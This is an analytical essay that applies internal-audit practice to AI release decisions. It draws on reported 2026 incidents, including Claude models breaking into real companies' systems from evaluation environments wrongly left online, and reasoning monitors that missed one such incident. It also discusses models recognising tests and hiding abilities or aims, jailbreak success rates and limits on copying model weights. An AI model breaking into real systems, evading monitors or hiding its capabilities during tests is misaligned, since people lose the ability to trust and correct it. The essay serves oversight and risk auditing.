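The mildest public cases of controls failing in practice come from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its scaling policy. Besides the late evaluations and missing techniques, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because existing methods could not predict the margin with confidence. They also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with ones they considered better, without updating the policy, though its wording left unclear whether they had to.

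The control in each case was a written requirement that somebody had to turn into a test. A month or two before the deadline, an auditor could have listed everything the policy required and asked which evaluation covered each item, who owned it and when it was due. The auditor would have found no evaluation for the safety margin while there was still time to run another test or openly change the requirement.

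Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. The claim of minimal risk is easy to believe for a three-day delay, but harder to check for the missing techniques, because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is.

### Isolation that nobody checked

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved a more basic control. When staff test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, they rely on the test environment being cut off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular left environments that Irregular had built connected to the internet, without either company knowing. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation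 with no internet access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

An auditor who asked either company whether the environment was isolated would have received an honest but wrong answer, and the written instructions would have seemed to confirm it. Before any evaluation began, the auditor could have tested the isolation by trying to connect from inside the environment to an outside machine that the auditor controlled. If the machine received anything, the evaluation should not start. The auditor, or the staff who own the control, would need to repeat the test whenever someone changed the environment.

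Anthropic similarly wrote that carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly.

The detective controls were also slow. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then moved quickly. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), it suspended all cyber evaluations on the day the review began, identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic was still trying to reach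 the third.

The count of three turned out to be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The company's first review had covered about 141,000 transcripts that staff believed to be the relevant ones, but it missed a set from other evaluations with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine.

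Even a careful search of a list can't find cases that are missing from it. Auditors call this a completeness problem. The usual precaution is to compare the list with a record that someone else made for another purpose, such as bills for computing time, and explain any differences.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, though an auditor would want people to read a sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

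Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the models' behavior. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, a conclusion based mainly on repeated statements in Claude's reasoning. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence. Reading a model's reasoning is closer to inquiry than to inspection, because the reasoning is the model's own account of what it is doing.

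The later investigation reran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. Rerunning the models was a form of reperformance, and it undermined the explanation that the weaker evidence had supported.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

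Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed another failure. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the classifiers for biological weapons had been inactive since May 2025 on platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access, and the gap covered nearly 133 million exchanges. Outside firms recruited these contractors, and many of the firms did not vet them well enough to stop even an unsophisticated bad actor.

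The auditor first lists every route by which anyone can reach the model, including staff tools and contractor platforms. The auditor then sends a harmless request through each route that the classifier should recognise as a test, and checks that the system both blocked and logged it. This is a better test than inspecting the alert log, which was empty for those contractor platforms and might have led an auditor to conclude that the contractors were following the rules.

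Making that list may be the hardest part. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report had not considered that risk could arise on the contractor platforms. Comparing alert rates might still have exposed the gap. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the old exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 of them, or about nine per million, so a platform with that much traffic and no alerts should have looked odd.

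Of the flagged exchanges, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Reviewers read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming exchanges. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations whose purpose could have been either harmless or harmful. This is good evidence about the exchanges that Sonnet 5 flagged, but weaker evidence about the other 133 million, because it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind.

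### Finding out late

On the same contractor platforms, a few people exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Clubic reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. But the access had been open for several weeks, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. An auditor who measured only the response time would overrate this control.

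OpenAI had a longer delay. One of its agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the affair lasted until September because OpenAI was late both in learning of the access and in reporting it. Monitoring should reveal what an agent has done, and a separate procedure should ensure that the people affected are told. These two controls can fail independently, and they need different fixes. For example, better alerts would not speed up a report that lawyers hold for a month, and a strict reporting deadline has no effect until someone notices the incident.

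An auditor could have tested both in advance with a staged incident. For Tern, the auditor would have an agent take a forbidden but harmless action against a dummy website in a sealed copy of the system, without warning the people on duty. The auditor would then record when the action happened, when the monitor raised an alert, when a person read it, and when someone drafted the notice to the website's supposed owner. If the alert arrived in seconds but the notice took three weeks, the auditor would know that the delay came after the alert. The exercise should include at least one action that the monitor is unlikely to catch, to test whether anyone would discover it another way.

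### Grading failures

A late alert review and an open internet connection are both control failures, but a board needs to know which is more serious. Under the PCAOB standard, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large the error could be. It does not depend on whether an error has occurred. Financial auditors call the most serious failures material weaknesses and report them in writing to management and the board's audit committee.

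Replacing "error" with "harm" gives a workable scale for a model release. Reviewers found no clear misuse on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but that would not lower the grade much, because tens of thousands of people could use a capable model without the filter for eleven months, and the company could not control whether any of them tried to build a weapon.

Gomez and colleagues' illustrative finding about deleted incident data has a grade of medium, with an owner and a due date for the repair. Here is how an auditor might grade some invented failures at Tern's company:

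| Finding | Does another control compensate? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The C3 reviewer did not file her notes for one release, but her emailed questions and the replies survive | No need, because the review took place | Low |
| Nobody reads C2 alerts at weekends | Partly. C1 still blocks most attacks, but a user has two more days to get past it | Medium |
| Engineers skipped C4 for an urgent launch, and the fingerprints later matched | No. Nothing else would have stopped the wrong version | High |
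| C6 places no limit on Tern's email tool | No. C7 takes eight seconds to shut down a session, and Tern can send an email in one | High |

The engineers who skipped C4 released the right version, but they were lucky, and they could release the wrong one in the next urgent launch.

A compensating control makes up for the failure of another control. The PCAOB gives it credit only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters. With an AI agent, this often depends on how fast the control works. The monitor C7 takes eight seconds to respond, which is far too slow to stop an email but would be fast enough to interrupt a ten-minute copy of a customer's database, so it could compensate for some missing limits but not others.

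The second control also has to have been working at the time. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. But staff had deliberately switched such safeguards off for the evaluations, so they could not compensate for the missing isolation. On the contractor platforms, one setting disabled both the filter and the log, which was the most obvious way to notice that the filter was off.

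The PCAOB accepts that a control can fail occasionally and still be effective, so the auditor has to find the cause of each failure. If one alert in 25 waited 26 hours because an analyst fell ill, the failure is probably minor. If it waited because nobody works on Sundays, the same delay will happen every week, and attackers may notice. The auditor also has to consider small failures together when they affect the same risk. For example, slow weekend reviews matter more if a suspended user can open a new account in five minutes.

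Auditors can tolerate much less deviation at a gate like C5, because it operates only a few times a year and one missed requirement could expose every customer to a dangerous model.

### The launch that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks like a public example of what auditors search for, a documented case in which safety concerns changed a release decision. Such a halt would be unlikely at a company whose approvals were a formality.

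This is only one case, though. With *n* = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% for the failure rate, so a gate that failed to stop 19 out of 20 unsafe launches could still have stopped this one. The formula also assumes that the case was picked at random, but this one became known because the launch stopped. If OpenAI had released another model with a requirement unmet, there might have been no announcement.

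It is also unclear what stopped the launch. A test result may have crossed a threshold that OpenAI set in advance, or executives may have used their discretion at a time when runaway agents were in the news. If they used discretion, they could release the next model even with the same test results. An auditor with access to the company would look for the date of the results, any threshold set in advance, and the name of the person who made the decision. The auditor would then compare the results for GPT-6.1 Astra with those for the models that OpenAI did release.

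## Residual risk and who may accept it

Once auditors know how well each control works, they can estimate residual risk, the risk that remains when each control counts only at its actual strength. The IIA, in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), defines it as the part of inherent risk that remains after management has acted. If staff have figures for the attacks and the controls, they can multiply them:

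harm that remains = attempted harm × share the first control misses × share the next control misses, and so on

Take R1, the risk that a user gets serious help from Tern with a cyberattack. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year. Each attempt is a whole project, such as breaking into a particular hospital, however many requests it takes. The misuse classifier (C1) misses 5% of these projects, which leaves 50. Account monitoring (C2) fails to catch 20% of those 50 in time, which leaves 10:

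1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

These 10 projects all got serious help, but some will still fail for other reasons, so fewer than 10 attacks will succeed. The formula also gives a small theft and a hospital shutdown equal weight, so a company that can distinguish them should calculate each separately.

### When controls miss the same attacks

The 20% must be monitoring's miss rate on attempts that have already got past the classifier. If attackers disguise their requests as routine maintenance, the disguise that fools the classifier may also make the account look ordinary to the people and software monitoring it. If monitoring misses 80% of the attempts that beat the classifier, 40 get past both instead of 10.

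Testing each control separately might not reveal that both tend to miss the same attempts. Suppose a classifier blocks 950 of 1,000 attempts, and monitoring misses 160 of those 950 and 40 of the 50 that beat the classifier. An auditor who tested the controls separately would find miss rates of 5% and 20%, multiply them and report that 10 attempts got past both, when 40 did. The two rates are compatible with any number from 0 to 50.

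False confidence in layered controls comes mainly from assuming that the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, each added layer makes the estimated risk much smaller, even if nobody has checked whether the layers fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai discuss methods of making models themselves safe and conclude only tentatively, from theory, that many of these methods share weaknesses, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers and monitoring.

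They also argue that developers should often prefer a safeguard that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often. Suppose Tern's company could replace its monitoring with a system that misses 40% of attempts, but whose misses are independent of the classifier's. On its own, the new system is twice as likely to miss an attempt. But only 20 attempts would get past both it and the classifier (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40), half as many as with the existing monitoring.

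Controls can fail together because they use similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of AI models showing that their errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that builds its classifier and its monitoring from the same model should therefore expect both to miss some of the same problems, and upgrading both may not fix this.

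The layers may also depend on each other by design. In 2024, Anthropic described a possible monitoring system in which a weaker model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. This saves computing power, but the stronger model never examines what the weaker one lets through. Management can also weaken several layers at once. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety as a weakness that many methods share, and an executive worried about sales might loosen the classifier and cut the number of analysts in the same month.

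An auditor can measure the dependence by running attacks that have already beaten the classifier against the monitoring, though there may not be many such attacks. If testers have found ten and monitoring misses two, the observed miss rate is 20%, but the 95% upper limit is about 51%. The number of remaining attempts, which the company estimates at 10, could then plausibly be 25.

### Counting a control that failed its test

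Nobody at Tern's company reads C2 alerts at weekends. If attempts come evenly through the week and weekend attackers finish before Monday, monitoring misses 20% of attempts on five days and all of them on the other two, or about 43% overall. Even if its failures are otherwise independent of the classifier's, about 21 attempts remain instead of 10, and the number will rise if attackers learn that weekend alerts go unread.

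Staff can still credit monitoring for the weekdays, but they can't use the 20% figure from its design. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, where one setting turned off both the filter and its log, neither control deserved any credit. A planned repair deserves no credit until someone has tested it.

Sometimes a test shows that a control fails but not how often. The auditor can then ask for the risk estimate with and without that control. If the risk is acceptable without it, the release decision does not depend on how often the control fails. Otherwise, the company needs to measure the control's strength or add another control.

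### When staff have no figures

A company may have no idea how many serious attempts to expect. Staff can then combine a rating for inherent risk with a rating for the controls, using a grid like this:

| Inherent risk | Strong controls | Partly effective controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium residual risk | High | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

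If R1 starts as high and both controls do well in their separate tests, staff will rate its residual risk as medium. They would give the same rating whether 10 or 40 attempts remain, because the grid doesn't record whether the controls fail together. A control that passed three tests also gets the same "strong" rating as one that passed 300. The grid also has the problems that affect any score made from ordered bands.

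The grid is still useful for sorting a long list of risks. Before anyone relies on it for a release decision, an auditor could ask staff to note beside each rating the control it depends on most and what the rating would be if that control failed.

### Tolerance and thresholds

An estimate of residual risk does not tell anyone whether the risk is acceptable. For that, the company needs limits, and people often confuse three kinds:

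| Limit | What it applies to | Invented example for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The residual risk that the board will accept | No more than 20 serious attempts a year get past the controls |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards | The model can take over a well-defended test network |
| Residual-risk threshold | The estimate above which staff must stop the release | An estimate of more than 15 |

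The residual-risk threshold is below the tolerance here because the estimate could be wrong. Tern has crossed the capability threshold, so it needs its safeguards. If staff assume that the controls fail independently, they estimate a residual risk of 10 and release Tern, but if they measure the dependence, they get 40 and have to stop the release. Staff can't distinguish these cases by the capability threshold, because Tern's hacking ability is the same in both.

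Sources define "risk tolerance" differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats it as another name for a risk threshold. The IIA uses it for acceptable variation in performance, and calls the amount of risk an organisation will accept its "risk appetite". An auditor should agree on definitions with the board before reporting that anyone has exceeded a limit.

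Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

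In many industries, companies must make a risk between two such limits "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If Tern's board set limits of 20 and 2 and the estimate was 10, staff would still have to show that better weekend monitoring was not worth the money. Critics call the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

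Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because capability is only a proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how well society defends itself. A company can set risk thresholds in the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

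Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a firm limit on risk gives staff a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release. This seems right for a company that can test what a model does but can only guess at the number of attackers. The board then relies on the analysis that connects the capability thresholds to the risk thresholds, so an auditor should ask to see it.

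*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a risk threshold be worded so that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. An auditor can check the wording by giving the same test results to two qualified people who do not confer.

Even a precise threshold can mislead if it has recently changed. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes the system card for presenting this change as a clarification, and points out that a model below the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

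### How developers say that the remaining risk is acceptable

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires it to describe the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each type of threat and give an overall assessment. Anthropic must also explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no maximum level of risk, so Anthropic could call a risk significant and still accept it.

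Google wrote something similar in its 2018 AI principles. Where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one". Google DeepMind kept similar discretion in its February 2025 framework.

OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" in 2023, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by what a model could do, not by the likelihood and severity of harm. The conditions OpenAI added in 2025 for lowering its requirements came closer to a test of residual risk, but it did not quantify how large an increase in overall risk it would count as meaningful.

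An auditor can't easily test a decision made by weighing benefits against risks, although this is a sensible way to decide. Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements in it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of further safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. The company also earns money from a release, while people who never use the model may suffer the harm. An auditor can at least check whether staff wrote down the benefits before they saw the risk estimate, and whether those benefits include revenue.

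### From "very low" to "low"

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, describes this risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) bases its risk rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged the risk from Fable 5 to be very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying signs. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

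Anthropic's risk rating changed with the August Risk Report. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the company disclosed how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

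Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less sure of its own assessment, not because a test had shown Opus 5.5 to be more dangerous than Opus 5. Raising the rating for that reason is reasonable, and more honest than leaving it alone. But the rating now combines how likely the harm is with how confident the company is in its assessment. A board should ask for the two separately, because more testing might restore the company's confidence without reducing the danger.

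The sequence also shows that risk can rise without a change of band. Anthropic twice acknowledged that the risk was higher than for earlier models but kept the same label. Staff had identified the first three cybersecurity incidents by 24 July, the date on the Opus 5 card, so an auditor would ask whether the people who approved the "very low" rating knew about them.

To check a "low" risk rating, an auditor would need to know what range of probabilities "low" covers, over what period, for which models and for what degree of harm. The list of harms can also change, and ratings from before and after such a change do not cover quite the same risk. According to the LessWrong post, the assessment for Claude Opus 4.8 added two ways a model could cause a catastrophe: by undermining research at other AI companies and by undermining the decisions of major governments.

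The auditor would then examine the argument behind the rating, which the company's August Risk Report builds from eight claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" meant 5% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated would be 5% × 40%, or 2%. These numbers are invented and the calculation leaves out the claim about covert capabilities, but a director who had pictured one in a million would want to know if "low" could mean closer to one in 50.

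Several of the claims can be wrong for the same reason, just as several controls can fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes. A model that was good at recognising tests could hide its abilities in one evaluation and its aims in another, so two reassuring results might both be wrong. An auditor should ask which claims would still hold if the model had known about every test.

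The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes, but it isn't an independent reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that a model acting as a judge is biased towards models that resemble it.

METR has also reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR published the review on 20 October, four weeks after the date on the Opus 5.5 card. Outside reviewers with this access can judge whether the reasoning is coherent. An internal auditor should also be able to compare the reported results with the raw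 ones.

### The argument from marginal risk

A developer may accept a high risk on the grounds that its model adds little to it. Suppose 40 attackers a year get serious help from Tern, but 30 of them would have got equally good help from a competitor's model. Tern's marginal risk is 10 attackers a year. If the board's tolerance is 20 a year, the release passes if that limit applies to marginal risk but fails if it applies to total risk. The board has to specify which it means before anyone knows the result.

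There is a good case for looking at the marginal figure, because it measures what the release decision would change. Keeping Tern off the market would not stop the other 30 attackers. Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold limits how far an AI system may increase the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime.

If each company counts only the risk that its own model adds, they can all overlook a risk they create together. Suppose four companies sell similar models and any attacker can switch between them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not prevent any attacks, and so conclude that it adds no risk. But if all four withdrew their models, no attacker would get this help.

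The comparison must also be with help that attackers can actually get. A competitor's model restricted to vetted customers, or one with a much better classifier, would not have served the same 30 people. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi raises a related worry that a company could withhold a powerful model because it is too dangerous, then use its existence to justify weaker precautions for a less powerful one. He did not think Anthropic had done this with Opus 4.8, but called it "a pattern to watch for".

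Anthropic's policy requires extra reporting when the company considers the absolute risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

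If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve the report, so the executives who prepare the decision have an interest in calling the role minor. An auditor could test their classification by removing the comparison with competitors from the draft and asking the executives whether they would still approve it. If they would not, the argument played a major role.

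### Who may accept a risk

At Tern's company, executives may accept a residual risk within the tolerance the board has set. Only the board may accept a risk above that tolerance. Auditors may not accept a risk at any level.

A board may not have the right to accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of people outside the company. In some fields, a risk is acceptable only if the people exposed to it have consented, but a company cannot get consent from everyone a cyberattack might affect. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. Until regulators set them, a board can at least avoid treating public harm as a business loss to set against revenue.

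IIA Standard 11.5 applies when the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's appetite or tolerance allows. Suppose staff told Tern's board that 10 attempts a year would get through, and the auditors find that the number is 40. The head of safeguards engineering knows about the problem but wants to launch on Friday and fix the monitoring next quarter.

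The chief audit executive should first raise the matter with the manager responsible and try to agree on a plan. If that fails, the chief audit executive must discuss it with senior management and, if senior management does not resolve it, take it to the board. The board then decides what to do. The IIA states that resolving the risk is not the chief audit executive's responsibility.

Managers sometimes accept a risk without saying so. The IIA notes that a chief audit executive may infer this when management makes too little progress on repairs it agreed to make. If the weekend gap in Tern's monitoring is still open after two missed deadlines, the company has in practice accepted the risk, though no executive has signed the decision. The IIA recommends recording the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, who accepted the risk, and the date.

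These steps could easily take longer than the time left before a launch. The IIA leaves the timing to each organisation, so Tern's board should agree in advance to receive any unresolved objection at least two working days before a release, and to hold the release until it has answered. At Anthropic, the board normally receives a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it, so an auditor who waited until then might be objecting to a model that customers were already using.

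The process also depends on the board having said how much risk it will accept. If Tern's directors had never set the figure of 20, the head of safeguards engineering could reply that 40 was within their tolerance, and nobody could prove otherwise. The chief audit executive would then have to ask the directors for a limit, preferably before telling them what limit would allow the launch.

If the directors hear the objection and accept the 40 anyway, the chief audit executive has met the standard. Before sending final audit results outside the organisation, including to a regulator or the press, the chief audit executive must consult lawyers, senior management or both as required, unless laws or regulations provide otherwise.

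## Assessing controls when the risk cannot be measured

Both estimates for R1, that 10 or 40 attempts a year would get past Tern's controls, were based on an invented figure of 1,000 serious attempts. A real company may have no such figure for a new model. For the worst harms, it may also not know how much the model helps an attacker, because tests of this have often been inconclusive.

### The sceptic's argument

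A sceptic could say that this makes an audit of the release pointless:

1. Nobody can know the residual risk without knowing the inherent risk.
2. Nobody has measured the inherent risk.
3. Assurance is a statement about residual risk.
4. Therefore nobody can give assurance about the release.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. The first premise is false for a control that stops every attempt, since no risk would remain however many attempts there were, but no safeguard on a language model is that good. The second premise is nearly true for catastrophic misuse.

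The third premise is the weakest. Gomez and colleagues, citing the IIA, define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes are effective. Such statements describe the controls rather than how much risk is left. Schuett similarly describes auditing as checking whether something complies with predefined criteria. An auditor who recomputes Tern's fingerprints can report that C4 worked even if they don't know how dangerous Tern is.

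The sceptic can reply that an effective control has to be effective enough for the risk. A lock that is adequate for a garden shed is inadequate for a laboratory that stores smallpox, so nobody can choose a lock without knowing what it protects. The IIA's standards require auditors to ask whether the criteria are adequate, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by only checking compliance with the company's own criteria.

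Even if the auditor can't predict how many attacks there will be, they can estimate how many the controls can handle. Suppose tests show that Tern's classifier and monitoring together miss 4% of serious attempts, and the board will tolerate 20 missed attempts a year. The controls are then adequate for up to 500 serious attempts a year. The auditor can't say whether there will be 300 or 3,000, but can tell the board that the release depends on there being no more than 500. The directors can ask whether that is plausible, and staff can watch for signs that it is wrong.

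Auditors and developers have at least five ways to work with a missing measurement. None of them supplies it.

### Assuming the higher level of risk

If staff can't show that a model is well below a capability threshold, they can treat the threshold as crossed and apply the matching safeguards. They then check that the model is well below the next threshold, which is usually easier to show because that threshold is further away.

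In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first model released under them, without having determined whether it needed them. A model needs these safeguards if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model was far enough below this threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic noted that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. It did determine that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

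OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra on 6 August 2026. After a few days of strong test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, reports that staff paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

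On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. If the company had waited for that confirmation, it might have introduced some of the stricter controls more than three weeks later than it did.

An auditor can test such a decision without settling how dangerous the model is, by listing the safeguards that the higher level requires and checking that each one is in place and works. If all of them pass, the company has the protection its own policy requires for the worse case. Whether that protection is enough depends on how well the policy matches safeguards to capabilities, and the people who wrote it had no measurement to work from either.

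The safeguards may also cover less than the label suggests. The ASL-3 threshold concerned four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's new classifiers at first covered only biological ones, and the company was considering extending them to the others. An auditor who recorded only "ASL-3 safeguards active" would have missed this gap.

A precautionary label can also leave it unclear which duties apply. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one the company treats as if it had. The commenter wondered whether this meant Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. An auditor should list every duty that begins when a model "reaches" a level and get the company to say in writing whether a precautionary designation triggers each one.

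The company also needs a rule for returning to a lower level of safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. That is fair, but removing a safeguard should require evidence at least as strong as the company would have needed to launch without it. Otherwise, staff could adopt the safeguards for the launch, when scrutiny is high, and drop them a few months later based on the same inconclusive tests.

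The approach fails at the top of the scale. Critical was the highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, so staff who could not tell how far a model had exceeded it would have no stricter safeguards to adopt.

### Testing against a stated attacker

An auditor may not know how many people will attack a control, but can find out how hard the control is to beat. The company states who the attackers are, what access they have, how long they get and what counts as success. Testers with the same access and time then try to beat the control. This produces a finding such as "Six experienced testers with ordinary customer accounts each spent 100 hours attacking the control, and none got a complete answer to more than two of the ten questions."

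Anthropic's 2025 standard for releasing models required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The word "consistently" matters because the experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger came from help with long, error-prone processes that require repeated questions. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards at preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on nearly any request, rather than at blocking single facts that anyone can look up.

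But Anthropic left the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark out of the criterion. It explained that a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly staff could detect and fix a jailbreak. That is true, so someone has to set all three before each test. An auditor would check that that person did so before seeing the results.

Some security controls can be tested with simple arithmetic. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who has already broken in would need 200 days to copy them, and the security team would have 200 days to notice. An auditor can establish this by trying to send a large dummy file, whether there is one thief in the world or a thousand. (The figures are invented, and Anthropic called its own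 limits preliminary.)

Percentages need more care. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on that set, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, eight attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, though the classifiers might still stop the attack. The percentage also does not measure how long it took to find the jailbreaks that worked, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

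The choice of which attackers to defend against can depend on the risk that cannot be measured. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted attacks by states. It left out about ten non-state groups with resources similar to a state's, and states that specifically target the company, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If this claim about inherent risk is wrong, the controls could pass every test and still be inadequate.

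### Auditing the measurement

An evaluation that can delay a release is part of a control, so an auditor can test it like any other control, without judging how dangerous the model is. The auditor checks whether staff tested the right version, tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, kept every result, looked for signs that the model had cheated or recognised that it was being tested, and reported what they could not determine.

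OpenAI's work on Astra includes an example of a company correcting such a process itself. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that the model might have learned some answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws. An auditor would want to know whether a rule requires this second test or someone happened to think of it.

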